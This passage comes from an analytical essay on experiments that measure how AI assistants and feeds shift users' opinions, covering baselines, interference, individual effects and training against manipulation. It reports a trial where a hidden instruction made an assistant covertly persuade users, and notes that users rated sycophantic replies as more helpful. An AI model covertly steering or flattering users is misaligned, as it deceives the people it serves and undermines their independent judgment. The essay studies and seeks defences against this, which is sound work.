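Some users noticed the attempt to persuade them. Compared with the control group, the stealth group agreed more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (0.113 SD each). Their reported trust and actual use did not change detectably. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this on its customers would risk losing some of them, and that more forceful persuasion would be easier to notice.

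The researchers also took opening messages from the stealth group's conversations and had a model write openly persuasive replies to them. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scored these replies 0.41 SD lower than the stealth replies. Training on users' approval might therefore discourage an assistant from arguing against users. It would not protect them against influence they enjoy, such as the sycophantic replies that users rated as more helpful in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

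### Do survey trials overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. Their result does rule out a simple way of using those experiments, which is to take an effect of 9 or 13 points and apply it to everyone who has an assistant. The average effect across users depends on how many have a persuasive conversation:

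average effect = share who have the conversation × average effect on those who have it

If one user in 20 had a conversation as persuasive as the average one in the 2025 trials, the average opinion across all users would move by about 0.5 points at first (0.05 × 9.4) and by about 0.2 points after a month.

The design of the field experiment should have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues chose an issue that few Americans have firm opinions about and that touches on everyday subjects such as work and money. They also added features that steered users toward economics, and they paid people to keep talking. Conversations about elections are otherwise rare, making up about 0.7 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform and about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026.

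Other features point the opposite way. The experiment tested one issue and one instruction, which prioritized avoiding suspicion over changing minds. A company could also train a model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025, instead of only adding a paragraph to its instructions. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may use an assistant, and nearly half of the people who encountered the argument did not do so until the last three weeks.

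The choice of a single issue may matter most. An assistant that leaned slightly to one side on every political subject would have many more opportunities to influence users than one that promoted only basic income. In the Anthropic analysis, about 5.75 percent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At ten conversations a week, the average user would have between four and five such conversations over eight weeks, though a minority of users probably have most of them. Velez and colleagues reply that outside auditors could detect a general slant more easily. That may well be right, but it doesn't address how large the slant's effect would be.

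Their trial compared the hidden instruction with an ordinary assistant, so any influence the ordinary assistant had on people's views was present in every group and cancelled out. The small stealth effect is therefore not an upper bound on how much assistants influence people without being instructed to. The argument from rarity also doesn't apply to subjects that users raise themselves. The woman who complains to an assistant about her brother in every conversation is exposed to its view of him each time, in replies about the thing she asked.

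## What each comparison group is a baseline for

The experiments so far estimate different baselines, which the table lists by type of experiment. In a deactivation experiment, the people who stop using the service supply the baseline, although published papers usually call them the treatment group.

| Design | Who is compared | Earlier exposure | What replaces the system or treatment | Length | Baseline |
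|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | Regular users who would leave for a moderate payment | A month to many years | Other apps, offline activities, other people | 1 to 6 weeks | This user, stopping now |
| Assigned access | Volunteers, many of whom already use AI | Varies | Another version, or the person's usual habits | 2 to 4 weeks | This user, without this additional chatbot or with a different one |
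| Twitter's holdout | Randomly chosen accounts | Twitter, but never its personalized feed | Chronological feed | About 4 years | This user, on Twitter without the algorithm |
| Feed swap | Established users | Usually years with the algorithm | Chronological feed | 7 weeks to 3 months | This user, on a chronological feed for now |
| Reranking | Established users | Usually years with the ordinary feed | Ordinary feed | 7 days to about 4 months | This user, on the ordinary feed |
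| Spotify's podcast trial | Users new to podcasts on the service | Music recommendations | The most popular podcasts | 2 weeks | This user, with less personal recommendations |
| Persuasion trial | Volunteers, mostly from paid survey sites | Whatever they have already heard about the issue | Placebo conversation or none | Usually minutes | This user, without this conversation |

None of these designs estimates the outcome for a user who was never exposed. Twitter's holdout group comes closest, but its members still used Twitter, and other people's personalized feeds affected which posts reached them.

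Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, uses 16-year-olds to illustrate the gap between an ideal trial and a typical one. The ideal trial would compare 16-year-olds who have never used social media with those who started at 14. In a typical trial, both groups have already used it for two years and differ only in their use over the last three weeks.

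The effect of a short absence can even be the opposite of the long-term effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of long-term smokers who quit for two weeks, become irritable and gain weight. A trial of that length would make smoking look good for mood and weight, because the health benefits of quitting take much longer to appear.

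"Stopping now" may also mean something different for a new user than for a long-time one. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer (p = 0.021), while the drop did not differ detectably by daily time with AI. Assistants may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But the researchers didn't randomize how long people had held an account, and early adopters may differ from others in ways that affect how they respond to losing AI.

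### Influence that both groups share

These trials change what one person uses while nearly everyone around them carries on as before. Felton describes several ways social media can still affect someone who has quit. Friends show them posts or pass on their own anxiety. If those friends now socialize mostly online, the person who quit may be left out. News organizations may also publish more of the negative stories that spread well on social media, and people who have quit read those too. AI assistants could have similar effects. For example, someone who has given up ChatGPT might still take advice from a sister who asked it.

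All of these are forms of interference, in which one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Recruiting participants from across a country makes them unlikely to influence each other, but as Felton points out, it does not remove the influence of people outside the trial. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their 2020 experiments and note that removing Facebook for many people at once could change how people get information and what the media cover.

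Suppose that without AI assistants, people's agreement that their city should build more housing would average 50 out of 100. Assistants then come into wide use and tend to favor building. Journalists consult them and users repeat their arguments to friends, so agreement rises by 5 points, even among people who have never used one. Users' agreement rises by another point, to 56. If a trial takes the assistant away from some users and its direct effect wears off completely, their average falls to 55, and the trial measures an effect of 1 point.

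Let Y(a, b) be a person's outcome, where a is 1 if that person uses an assistant and b is 1 if most other people do. The full effect on a user is:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

6 = 1 + 5

The trial estimates only the first bracket. The other 5 points are present in both groups, so they cancel. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the 1 point more precise. If the shared shift had been −1 instead of 5, the trial's estimate would still be 1 point, although the full effect would be zero.

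Interference could also mislead researchers who repeat a trial every few years. If the shared shift grew to 8 points, and the extra effect on users shrank to half a point because they now heard the same arguments everywhere, the measured effect would fall even though assistants' total influence had grown.

Shared effects can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a nationwide American experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends. If the researchers had not analyzed friends, they would have found less than a fifth of the additional votes.

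### When everyone leaves at once

What people do instead of using a service also depends on who else has left it. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young American TikTok users in January 2025, when a national ban seemed likely. They asked how much each person would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks, first if TikTok stayed available, then if only that person lost it and if everyone lost it.

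Losing TikTok while others kept it did not make people value Snapchat more on balance. Compared with that situation, the share of people who valued an app more under a ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 15.5 percentage points for Snapchat, 16.0 for YouTube and 25.0 for Instagram. Under a ban, people expected their friends and the makers of videos to move to other apps too. A deactivation experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving a service while others stay, when the alternatives may be less attractive than they would be if everyone had left.

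The same researchers studied more than 800 University of Chicago students who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut from those apps, the students spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, a replacement rate of 86 percent. Earlier trials of individual deactivation found rates of 9 to 41 percent. But this study had no randomized comparison group, so other changes during those weeks could account for part of the difference.

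Interference can affect whether people think a platform is worth having. In experiments by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), college students valued their access to TikTok and Instagram when others kept using them. Once the researchers accounted for the harm of being left out, the estimated value of each platform was negative, and many active users preferred that the platform not exist.

### Randomizing whole communities

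Researchers can capture some shared influence by assigning treatment to whole schools or towns instead of individuals, or by varying the share of people treated in each place. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues varied this share in Mexico, using nonpartisan Facebook ads about how local governments had spent public money. IAST's *Can Facebook help to keep politicians in check?* reports that the campaign targeted 80 percent of the electorate in some municipalities and 20 percent in others. In the targeted precincts, the vote share of the incumbent parties with the least misspending rose by 6 to 7 percentage points. The effect was largest in the 80 percent municipalities, where it also reached precincts that the ads had not targeted. A trial that compared only targeted and untargeted voters within one town would have counted some of that influence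 as part of the baseline.

Two British trials apply the idea to teenagers' social media use. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (2025), a public trial registry entry, describes one that randomized whole schools, with a target of 14,000 pupils. Schools in the treatment group encouraged pupils to use an app to cut back together. The trial's main outcome is how much time pupils say they spend on social media, so it will provide little evidence about their beliefs.

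The other, described in ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), measures anxiety. It is due to run in Bradford, England, until May 2027. It will randomize 30 to 36 school year groups, with about 4,500 pupils. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half the groups to an hour of social media a day and block it at night. Each school will have year groups in both conditions, so friends and siblings in other years may still influence pupils.

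Assigning groups makes the estimates less precise, because pupils in the same year group tend to resemble one another. The usual correction divides the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people per group and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. In Bradford, m would be about 136. If ρ were 0.02, the divisor would be 3.7, and the trial would be about as precise as one that randomized 1,200 pupils individually.

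Getting a whole community to comply is also harder than recruiting willing individuals. Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that found suggestive evidence of larger effects per person when groups deactivate together. But only about 33 percent of the people around the main participants complied, so the trial did not show what happens when a whole group leaves. Communities also share national media, so the effects of changes in that media would cancel out of a comparison between communities, as they do when researchers randomize individuals.

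### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which created a comparison with communities that did not have it yet. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates of its arrival at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national student health survey. Their basic comparison is:

effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change over the same period at colleges that had not

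"Social Media and Mental Health" (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25 percent. The estimate includes the effects students had on each other. It also comes closer than any of the randomized trials to a baseline of people who were never exposed, because students at colleges Facebook had not yet reached had few close substitutes for it.

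Braghieri and colleagues did not randomly assign access to Facebook, so their estimate is valid only if, without Facebook, mental health would have followed parallel trends at colleges that got it earlier and colleges that got it later. They allowed for steady differences in trends. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey wave, who had been exposed for different lengths of time, but neither check can rule out every other explanation.

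The college rollout also tested an early version of Facebook. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that this version had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, so the result can't show what today's recommenders do. The rollout's estimate of 0.085 SD is close to the 0.09 SD improvement in well-being among people who left Facebook in 2018. But the two studies measured different outcomes in different people, and the college figure averages over students who never joined, so the similarity doesn't show that interference hardly matters.

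### Bans and changes of ownership

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X from August 30 to October 8, 2024, in an order covering about 40 million users. A ban on this scale removes much of the influence that people get from each other, but it leaves no similar users in the country with normal access. Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, therefore compared right-leaning with left-leaning users among 7,471 people who had often shared political news. Relative to left-leaning users, right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active during the ban, largely because more of them got around it.

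This comparison shows how the ban's effects differed between the two sides, but not any effect they shared. The researchers measured posting and news sharing, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed. The ban was also incomplete. FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X retoma* counted an average of 82,000 active users and 140,000 posts a day while it was in force, and some users moved to Bluesky and Threads. Lifting the ban didn't restore the earlier conditions either. Nine percent of the users Ventura and colleagues tracked never returned, and three months later X was still more conservative than before the ban.

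Users in another country can sometimes serve as the missing comparison group. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) studies the European Union's 2022 ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik by comparing Twitter users in five EU countries with users in Britain and Switzerland, where the ban did not apply. The comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the ban during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. Posts also cross borders, so the ban may have altered what British and Swiss users saw.

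Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 changed the platform for all its users at once. *Buying Followers* (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026) used surveys that followed more than 8,000 people and found that those who already used Twitter became more conservative on economic and social issues, though not on climate. Because the change reached every user, the study could not compare them with a random group who kept the old platform.

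### The shrinking pool of people without AI

For assistants, even the baselines in the table are becoming harder to measure. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. In its experiment, 57 developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

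METR estimated that AI made ten developers from its earlier study 18 percent faster (interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower) and 47 new developers 4 percent faster (15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). It considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because AI would likely have helped most with the developers who declined to take part and the tasks that participants held back. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from joining. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

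Experiments on beliefs face the same difficulty. People who rely heavily on an assistant for personal or political advice may refuse to join, or may join and secretly keep using it for the conversations they care about most.

People who have never used AI can't simply replace them. As fewer such people remain, they are more likely to be unusual, for instance because they object to AI or have little access to the internet. They also live among users and read media that AI has helped to write. In the notation above, their outcomes are closer to Y(0,1) than to Y(0,0), and recruiting more of them would not change that.

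Companies can still create a holdout group before they launch a new feature, as Twitter did in 2016. That would preserve a baseline for the feature, but the people in the group would already be exposed to AI assistants.

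## From a group average to one person

Even a comparison group that matched the right baseline exactly would give a developer only an average. In the X experiment, 19.6 percent of people who stayed on the chronological feed found the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. This difference of 5.6 percentage points is consistent with the algorithm changing the minds of 5.6 percent of people, but also with many other patterns of individual change.

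How each person would have answered on each feed puts them in one of four groups:

- A share *a* would agree on either feed.
- A share *t* would agree only on the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm moves them toward agreement.
- A share *w* would agree only on the chronological feed, so the algorithm moves them away from agreement.
- Everyone else would agree on neither.

The trial supplies two equations:

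a + w = 19.6

a + t = 25.2

Subtracting the first from the second gives t − w = 5.6. If the algorithm moved nobody away, w is 0 and t is 5.6. If nobody would have agreed on both feeds, a is 0, so t is 25.2 and w is 19.6. The share moved toward agreement is therefore between 5.6 and 25.2 percent, and the share moved away is between 0 and 19.6 percent. At the upper ends of both ranges, the algorithm would have changed the answers of almost 45 percent of people.

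A larger trial would measure the two percentages more precisely but would not narrow the range between these extremes, because each person still answers on only one feed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that this is true of nearly every trial with a yes-or-no outcome. The exception is when people with the same measured traits all give the same answer in at least one of the two groups. Kallus gives the example of a website test in which half the users shown each version of a page click on it. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have caused everyone who would not have clicked on the old version to click, and everyone who would have clicked not to.

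The same problem arises when asking whether the algorithm is responsible for one person's view. Take someone who used the algorithmic feed and finds the investigations unacceptable. By a formula that Tian and Pearl (2013) derive in *Probabilities of Causation*, the probability that this person would not have agreed on the chronological feed is at least

(25.2 − 19.6) / 25.2 ≈ 22 percent,

and it could be as high as 100 percent. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a party responsible for an exposure when it more than doubles the rate of an outcome. The lower limit is then above one half, so the exposure is more likely than not to be the cause. X's algorithm raised the rate of agreement by only 29 percent.

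### Outcomes on a scale

For ratings on a scale, the two groups' standard deviations limit how much individual effects can vary:

|SD₁ − SD₀| ≤ SD of individual effects ≤ SD₁ + SD₀

Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, explain where the limits come from. The variance of the individual effects is

SD₁² + SD₀² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₀,

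where r is the correlation between people's outcomes with the treatment and without it. No trial reveals r, because nobody has both outcomes. Setting r to 1 gives the lower limit and setting it to −1 gives the upper one.

In the invented trial on housing, keeping the assistant raised average agreement by 2 points, and the standard deviation (SD) was 20 points. If both groups had that SD, the SD of individual effects lies between 0 and 40 points. Everyone's agreement may have risen by exactly 2 points, or some people may have moved by 40 points in one direction and others by nearly as much in the other.

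*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the tightest possible limits on the share of people whose effect falls below any chosen value. If the housing ratings follow bell curves, the assistant could have made anywhere from 0 to 96 percent of people less supportive of building. At the upper limit, those people would have become only slightly less supportive, while the other 4 percent became much more supportive.

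Galanter and colleagues show that similar spreads in the treated and untreated groups do not prove that a treatment affects everyone about equally, contrary to what some medical researchers have argued. Equal spreads are compatible with the whole range from 0 to 40. They also warn against the opposite error of concluding that a treatment affects people differently because some patients improve during a trial and others do not. That could happen even if the treatment did the same for all of them, because people also change for other reasons.

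### What narrows the range

Researchers can narrow the range without any new assumption by calculating the limits separately for people with different measured traits and then averaging them. Suppose a fifth of the people in the X experiment were loyal Trump supporters, of whom 90 percent would agree on the chronological feed and 96 percent on the algorithmic one. Among everyone else, 2 percent and 7.5 percent would agree. The overall percentages are still 19.6 and 25.2. But the algorithm can have moved at most 4 percent of the supporters from agreeing to disagreeing, because only 4 percent of them disagree on the algorithmic feed. For the others, the limit is 2 percent, because only 2 percent of them agree on the chronological feed. Across the whole group, the limit is therefore 2.4 percent instead of 19.6.

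Traits help this much only if they nearly determine people's answers. The best predictor is usually the answer a person gave before the trial, but the X researchers asked about the investigations only at the end.

The table shows what different assumptions would imply for the X result.

| Assumption | Moved toward agreement | Moved away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 to 25.2% | 0 to 19.6% |
| People who would agree on one feed are no less likely than others to agree on the other | 5.6 to 20.3% | 0 to 14.7% |
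| The invented split by support for Trump | 5.6 to 8.0% | 0 to 2.4% |
| The algorithm moved nobody away | 5.6% | 0% |

The last assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, gives an exact answer. It is often reasonable in medicine but doubtful in politics, where a Democrat who sees more posts by conservative activists may react against them. According to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), group averages can contradict the assumption but typically can't confirm it. Lower agreement on the algorithmic feed would have shown that the algorithm moved some people away, but higher agreement doesn't show that it moved nobody away. Monotonicity also narrows the answer less for outcomes on a scale. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) shows that it can lower the upper limit on how often a treatment was responsible for a high score but doesn't change the lower limit.

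The assumption in the second row, that the two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated, is easier to accept. People who strongly favor building more housing would probably do so with or without an assistant. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) describes a negative correlation as unlikely once researchers have accounted for measured traits. In the housing trial, the assumption lowers the upper limit on the SD of individual effects from 40 points to 28, which is still 14 times the average effect.

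Researchers can also assume a cap on how far the treatment moves anyone, as *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes. If the assistant moved nobody in the housing trial by more than 10 points, the SD of individual effects is at most 9.8. But researchers can't get the cap from the trial, and a developer should worry most about the people who would exceed it.

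### Subgroup effects and causal forests

A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share measured traits. For people with traits x, it is

τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with traits x.

Randomization works within subgroups as it does overall, so a trial can estimate the effect among women over 40, for example, by comparing those who were treated with those who weren't. Choosing the subgroups is difficult because researchers who try dozens of them will find some whose effects differ by chance.

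A causal forest, a method introduced by Wager and Athey (2015) in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, lets a program search for subgroups while guarding against such chance findings. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), which applies the method to countries that adopted the euro, describes the steps:

1. The program draws a random sample of the data and divides it in two.
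2. In one part, it looks for the trait and cutoff that best separate cases with large effects from cases with small ones, such as age above or below 40. It then splits each of the resulting groups again, which produces a tree.
3. It uses the other part to estimate the effect in each final group. Because these cases played no role in forming the groups, a chance pattern that shaped the tree does not carry over into the estimates.
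4. It grows many such trees and averages their predictions.

The result is a separate number for each participant. Each number is an average over everyone with the same measured traits, although it looks like an individual effect. As *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) makes explicit, it leaves out whatever depends on traits nobody measured. For example, a forest might estimate the effect of sympathetic AI replies on women in their thirties who complain about a brother. Unless someone had recorded whether the brother behaved badly, the estimate would average over women whose brothers did and women whose brothers did nothing wrong.

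Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, constructs a case in which each person's effect is 1 + x + z. Researchers measure x but not z, and z tends to be low when x is high. With the right correlation, the average effect is exactly 1 at every value of x, so researchers would find, even with a perfect analysis, that the treatment helps every subgroup equally. Yet individual effects have an SD of about 2.8, and by my calculation the treatment harms 36 percent of people.

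Even subgroup effects can be hard to find. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods, including causal forests, on two trials of aspirin for stroke with about 40,000 patients in total. They fitted each method to two thirds of the patients and checked its predictions on the rest. Among the patients used for fitting, those predicted to be harmed by aspirin did do worse with it. That pattern disappeared in the remaining third, and no method passed the checks reliably.

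Aspirin's effect may vary little with the 16 to 19 traits the researchers used. Opinions may be more predictable than strokes, but most of the experiments on beliefs are far smaller than these two trials. A predicted effect for each user would therefore need the same check on people whose data were not used to fit the model. Gauthier and colleagues used a related forest method in the X experiment to adjust for differences between participants, not to look for subgroups.

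### How many people a subgroup needs

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the square of the effect it is looking for. With two equal groups, no earlier measurements and the usual significance threshold, the total is roughly

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in SD units. The 1.96 comes from the threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the size that Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks of hidden persuasion, N is about 27,000.

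Each subgroup needs 27,000 people, so a study of ten would need 270,000. Showing that two subgroups differ is harder still. Detecting a difference of 0.034 SD between the effects in two halves of a sample would take about 109,000 people, because each estimate uses half the data and both add uncertainty.

As in the persuasion trials, asking the same questions beforehand makes the estimates more precise. With a correlation of r between first and final answers, the required number falls to (1 − r²) of the original:

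| Correlation between first and final answers | People needed per subgroup |
|---|---|
| No first answers | 27,000 |
| 0.7 | 14,000 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 |

The width of the confidence interval in the hidden-persuasion experiment implies that adjusting for earlier answers and other factors removed about 80 percent of the variance. Even so, a trial of that size would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about half the time, and an analysis of a quarter of its sample would detect it only about one time in six. A subgroup analysis is therefore likely to either miss the effect or overestimate it. A company with millions of users could recruit enough people, provided they answered surveys.

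### Who AI influences more

In the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people with older accounts. The coefficient for account age was −0.109 SD, about as large as the average effect of −0.099 SD. I assume the researchers expressed account age in SD units. If so, leaving AI barely changed loneliness for someone whose account was one SD newer than average, and lowered it by about 0.2 SD for someone whose account was one SD older.

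The matching coefficient for daily time with AI was close to zero (0.002 SD, p = 0.965). But *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* relies on people's own estimates of that time, and the p-value implies an interval of about −0.09 to 0.09, so heavier use could still matter nearly as much as account age appears to. With 625 participants, neither result reliably predicts how a particular user would respond.

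People's starting opinions matter most clearly in persuasion trials. In the election experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), chatbots that argued for one candidate changed preferences mostly among the other candidate's supporters. Among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, the chatbot instead raised the stated likelihood of voting, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chatbot arguing for the other candidate. An average over all voters would obscure this difference between the two groups.

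Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 traits in their 2026 trials to see which predicted the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two did after correction for multiple tests:

- **Starting opinion.** The lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of agreement with the AI's position and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Some of this gap may arise because people who already agree have less room to move.
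- **Knowledge of the issue.** The lead was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th.

These figures measure the AI's advantage over people, not its total effect. The researchers also divided participants into 49 overlapping demographic, political and psychological subgroups. The AI had a statistically significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points in 45 of them, so its advantage was not limited to a few kinds of people.

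If people differed greatly in which arguments move them, and their traits predicted those differences, an AI that knew those traits should be much more persuasive. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's opinion and reasons, and trained some of the models on nine further details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites earlier work by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, which found that AI-written political ads matched to readers' personalities were only slightly more persuasive than other ads.

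The evidence on personal information is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. In the Polish part of the election experiment, a chatbot without personal information raised turnout intentions among one candidate's supporters by 5.2 points less than the standard chatbot (interval 1.0 to 9.4). But removing the personal information had no detectable effect on vote choice.

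Small gains from personalization show that these models could make little use of these traits, but people may still differ in how AI affects them. A chatbot without a profile also adapts to what people write during the conversation, so comparing it with one that has a profile understates how much tailoring takes place.

How easily AI sways someone also depends on the situation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions on physics, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for a right or a wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. People who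 scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted best. But the researchers assigned feedback at random and it made a large difference, so nobody has a single fixed level of persuadability. People rarely get such feedback on questions of politics or family.

### Trials in one person

Researchers can estimate an AI system's effect on one person more directly by switching the system on and off for that person in random order and comparing the on and off periods. Vegetabile points out that this method requires strong assumptions, because it uses measurements from one time to estimate what would have happened at another.

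The most important assumption is that the effect of each "on" period wears off before the next "off" measurement. Suppose a month with an assistant moves a woman's opinion by 10 points, and 40 percent of that change remains after a month without it, about the rate in the 2025 persuasion trials. Alternating months would then show a difference of 6 points instead of 10. If her opinion never moved back, the difference would be zero. Waiting longer before the "off" measurement reduces this problem only slowly, since some of the effect in the 2026 trials remained after ten months. The reduction in loneliness after two weeks without AI also lasted at least two weeks after people could use it again. Switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the views of established users.

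Hearing the same argument for more housing in a second "on" month is also a different treatment from hearing it in the first, because the argument is no longer new.

The other difficulty is that people asked the same question twice don't give exactly the same rating, even if nothing has changed their minds. If ratings have an SD of 20 points across people and repeated ratings have a correlation of 0.9, each rating carries random error with an SD of about 6 points, and the difference between two ratings has an SD of about 9 points. One person's rating could therefore easily change by 9 points without any change in their opinion.

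Averaging over many ratings reduces the noise. With that much error, detecting a 10-point effect in one person would take about 15 ratings, split between "on" and "off" periods. Detecting a 2-point effect would take more than 300, or six years of weekly surveys. The true numbers would be higher, because answers vary more over months than within one sitting and moods carry over from one day to the next. Frequent questions could also change the opinion they measure, or lead people to repeat their last answer from memory.

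Single-person trials are better suited to feelings that pass quickly. Someone could flip a coin each evening to decide whether to use a chatbot, and record their mood an hour later. In the trial that moved hostile posts within X's feed, for example, the feeds affected anger in the moment, but a survey about the previous week showed no significant difference.

For opinions, researchers could instead test the same person on many separate issues, with a persuasive conversation on some and a placebo conversation on others. Teng and colleagues did this on a small scale with moral judgments. The person's views don't have to return to where they started, so lasting effects are not a problem as long as a conversation about one issue doesn't change views on another. But the result is the person's average effect across the tested issues, and a woman who was hard to persuade about taxes and housing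 might still have let an assistant change her view of her brother.

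## Using comparison groups in training

Researchers have proposed several ways to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing its users. Each requires an estimate of how the users would have developed otherwise. Researchers have tried two of the three proposals below, but only on simulated users, and have not tried the third, so nobody knows how well they would work with estimates from real comparison groups.

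### Scoring replies as if opinions had not moved

Farquhar and colleagues start from what they call delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Instead of deciding which beliefs are good, they try to remove the system's incentive to change them. Ordinary training scores an action a by the reward that follows, including any reward gained by changing the delicate state Z:

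ordinary score = R(a, Z(a))

Their path-specific objective replaces Z(a), the state that the action would produce, with the state that a default action ā would have produced:

path-specific score = R(a, Z(ā))

Suppose a month of sympathetic replies would lower a woman's warmth toward her brother to 40 out of 100, and she would then rate the replies 9 out of 10. Balanced replies would leave her warmth at 55, and she would rate them 7. Ordinary training favors the sympathetic replies because their rating is higher. The path-specific score instead uses the rating she would give the sympathetic replies if her warmth were still at 55. If that rating is 6, the score favors the balanced replies.

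Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z(ā):

- A policy baseline simulates how the state would develop if the system followed a trusted default policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the state usually changes over time.
- A fixed baseline keeps the state where it is now, which works if it would change little anyway.

They tested all three baselines on a simulated recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Each baseline slowed the drift in users' preferences without making recommendations much less accurate, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, so removing a system's incentive to influence people does not stop it from influencing them as a side effect.

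The same could happen to the woman if she would rate sympathetic replies 8 even with her warmth at 55. The path-specific score would then favor those replies too, and her warmth would still fall to 40. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove.

They also note that experiments can't identify path-specific effects that extend beyond a single step. In the woman's case, a developer would need to know how she would rate a month of sympathetic replies if those replies hadn't influenced her opinion. Members of a holdout group formed their opinions without the assistant, but they haven't received the month of replies. A developer could show them one reply and ask for a rating, although their ratings may differ from hers.

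### Predicting and penalizing shifts in taste

Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Their user model learns from records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose:

1. The model estimates a person's current tastes from their history.
2. An assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice.
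3. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match people's actual choices.
4. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it make offers to the model, simulate a choice, add it to the history and repeat.

They then compare the predicted tastes with tastes they trust. One trusted version is the person's initial tastes. Another is the tastes the person would develop with a recommender that made random offers, which they call natural shifts and use as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance between predicted and trusted tastes is

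D = Σ average of [r(uₜ, xₜ) − r(u*ₜ, xₜ)],

where xₜ is the item chosen at time t, uₜ is the person's tastes under the new recommender, u*ₜ is the trusted tastes, and r is engagement. D is large when people engage with items that would have interested them much less if the recommender had not changed them. In training, the researchers add two terms to ordinary engagement:

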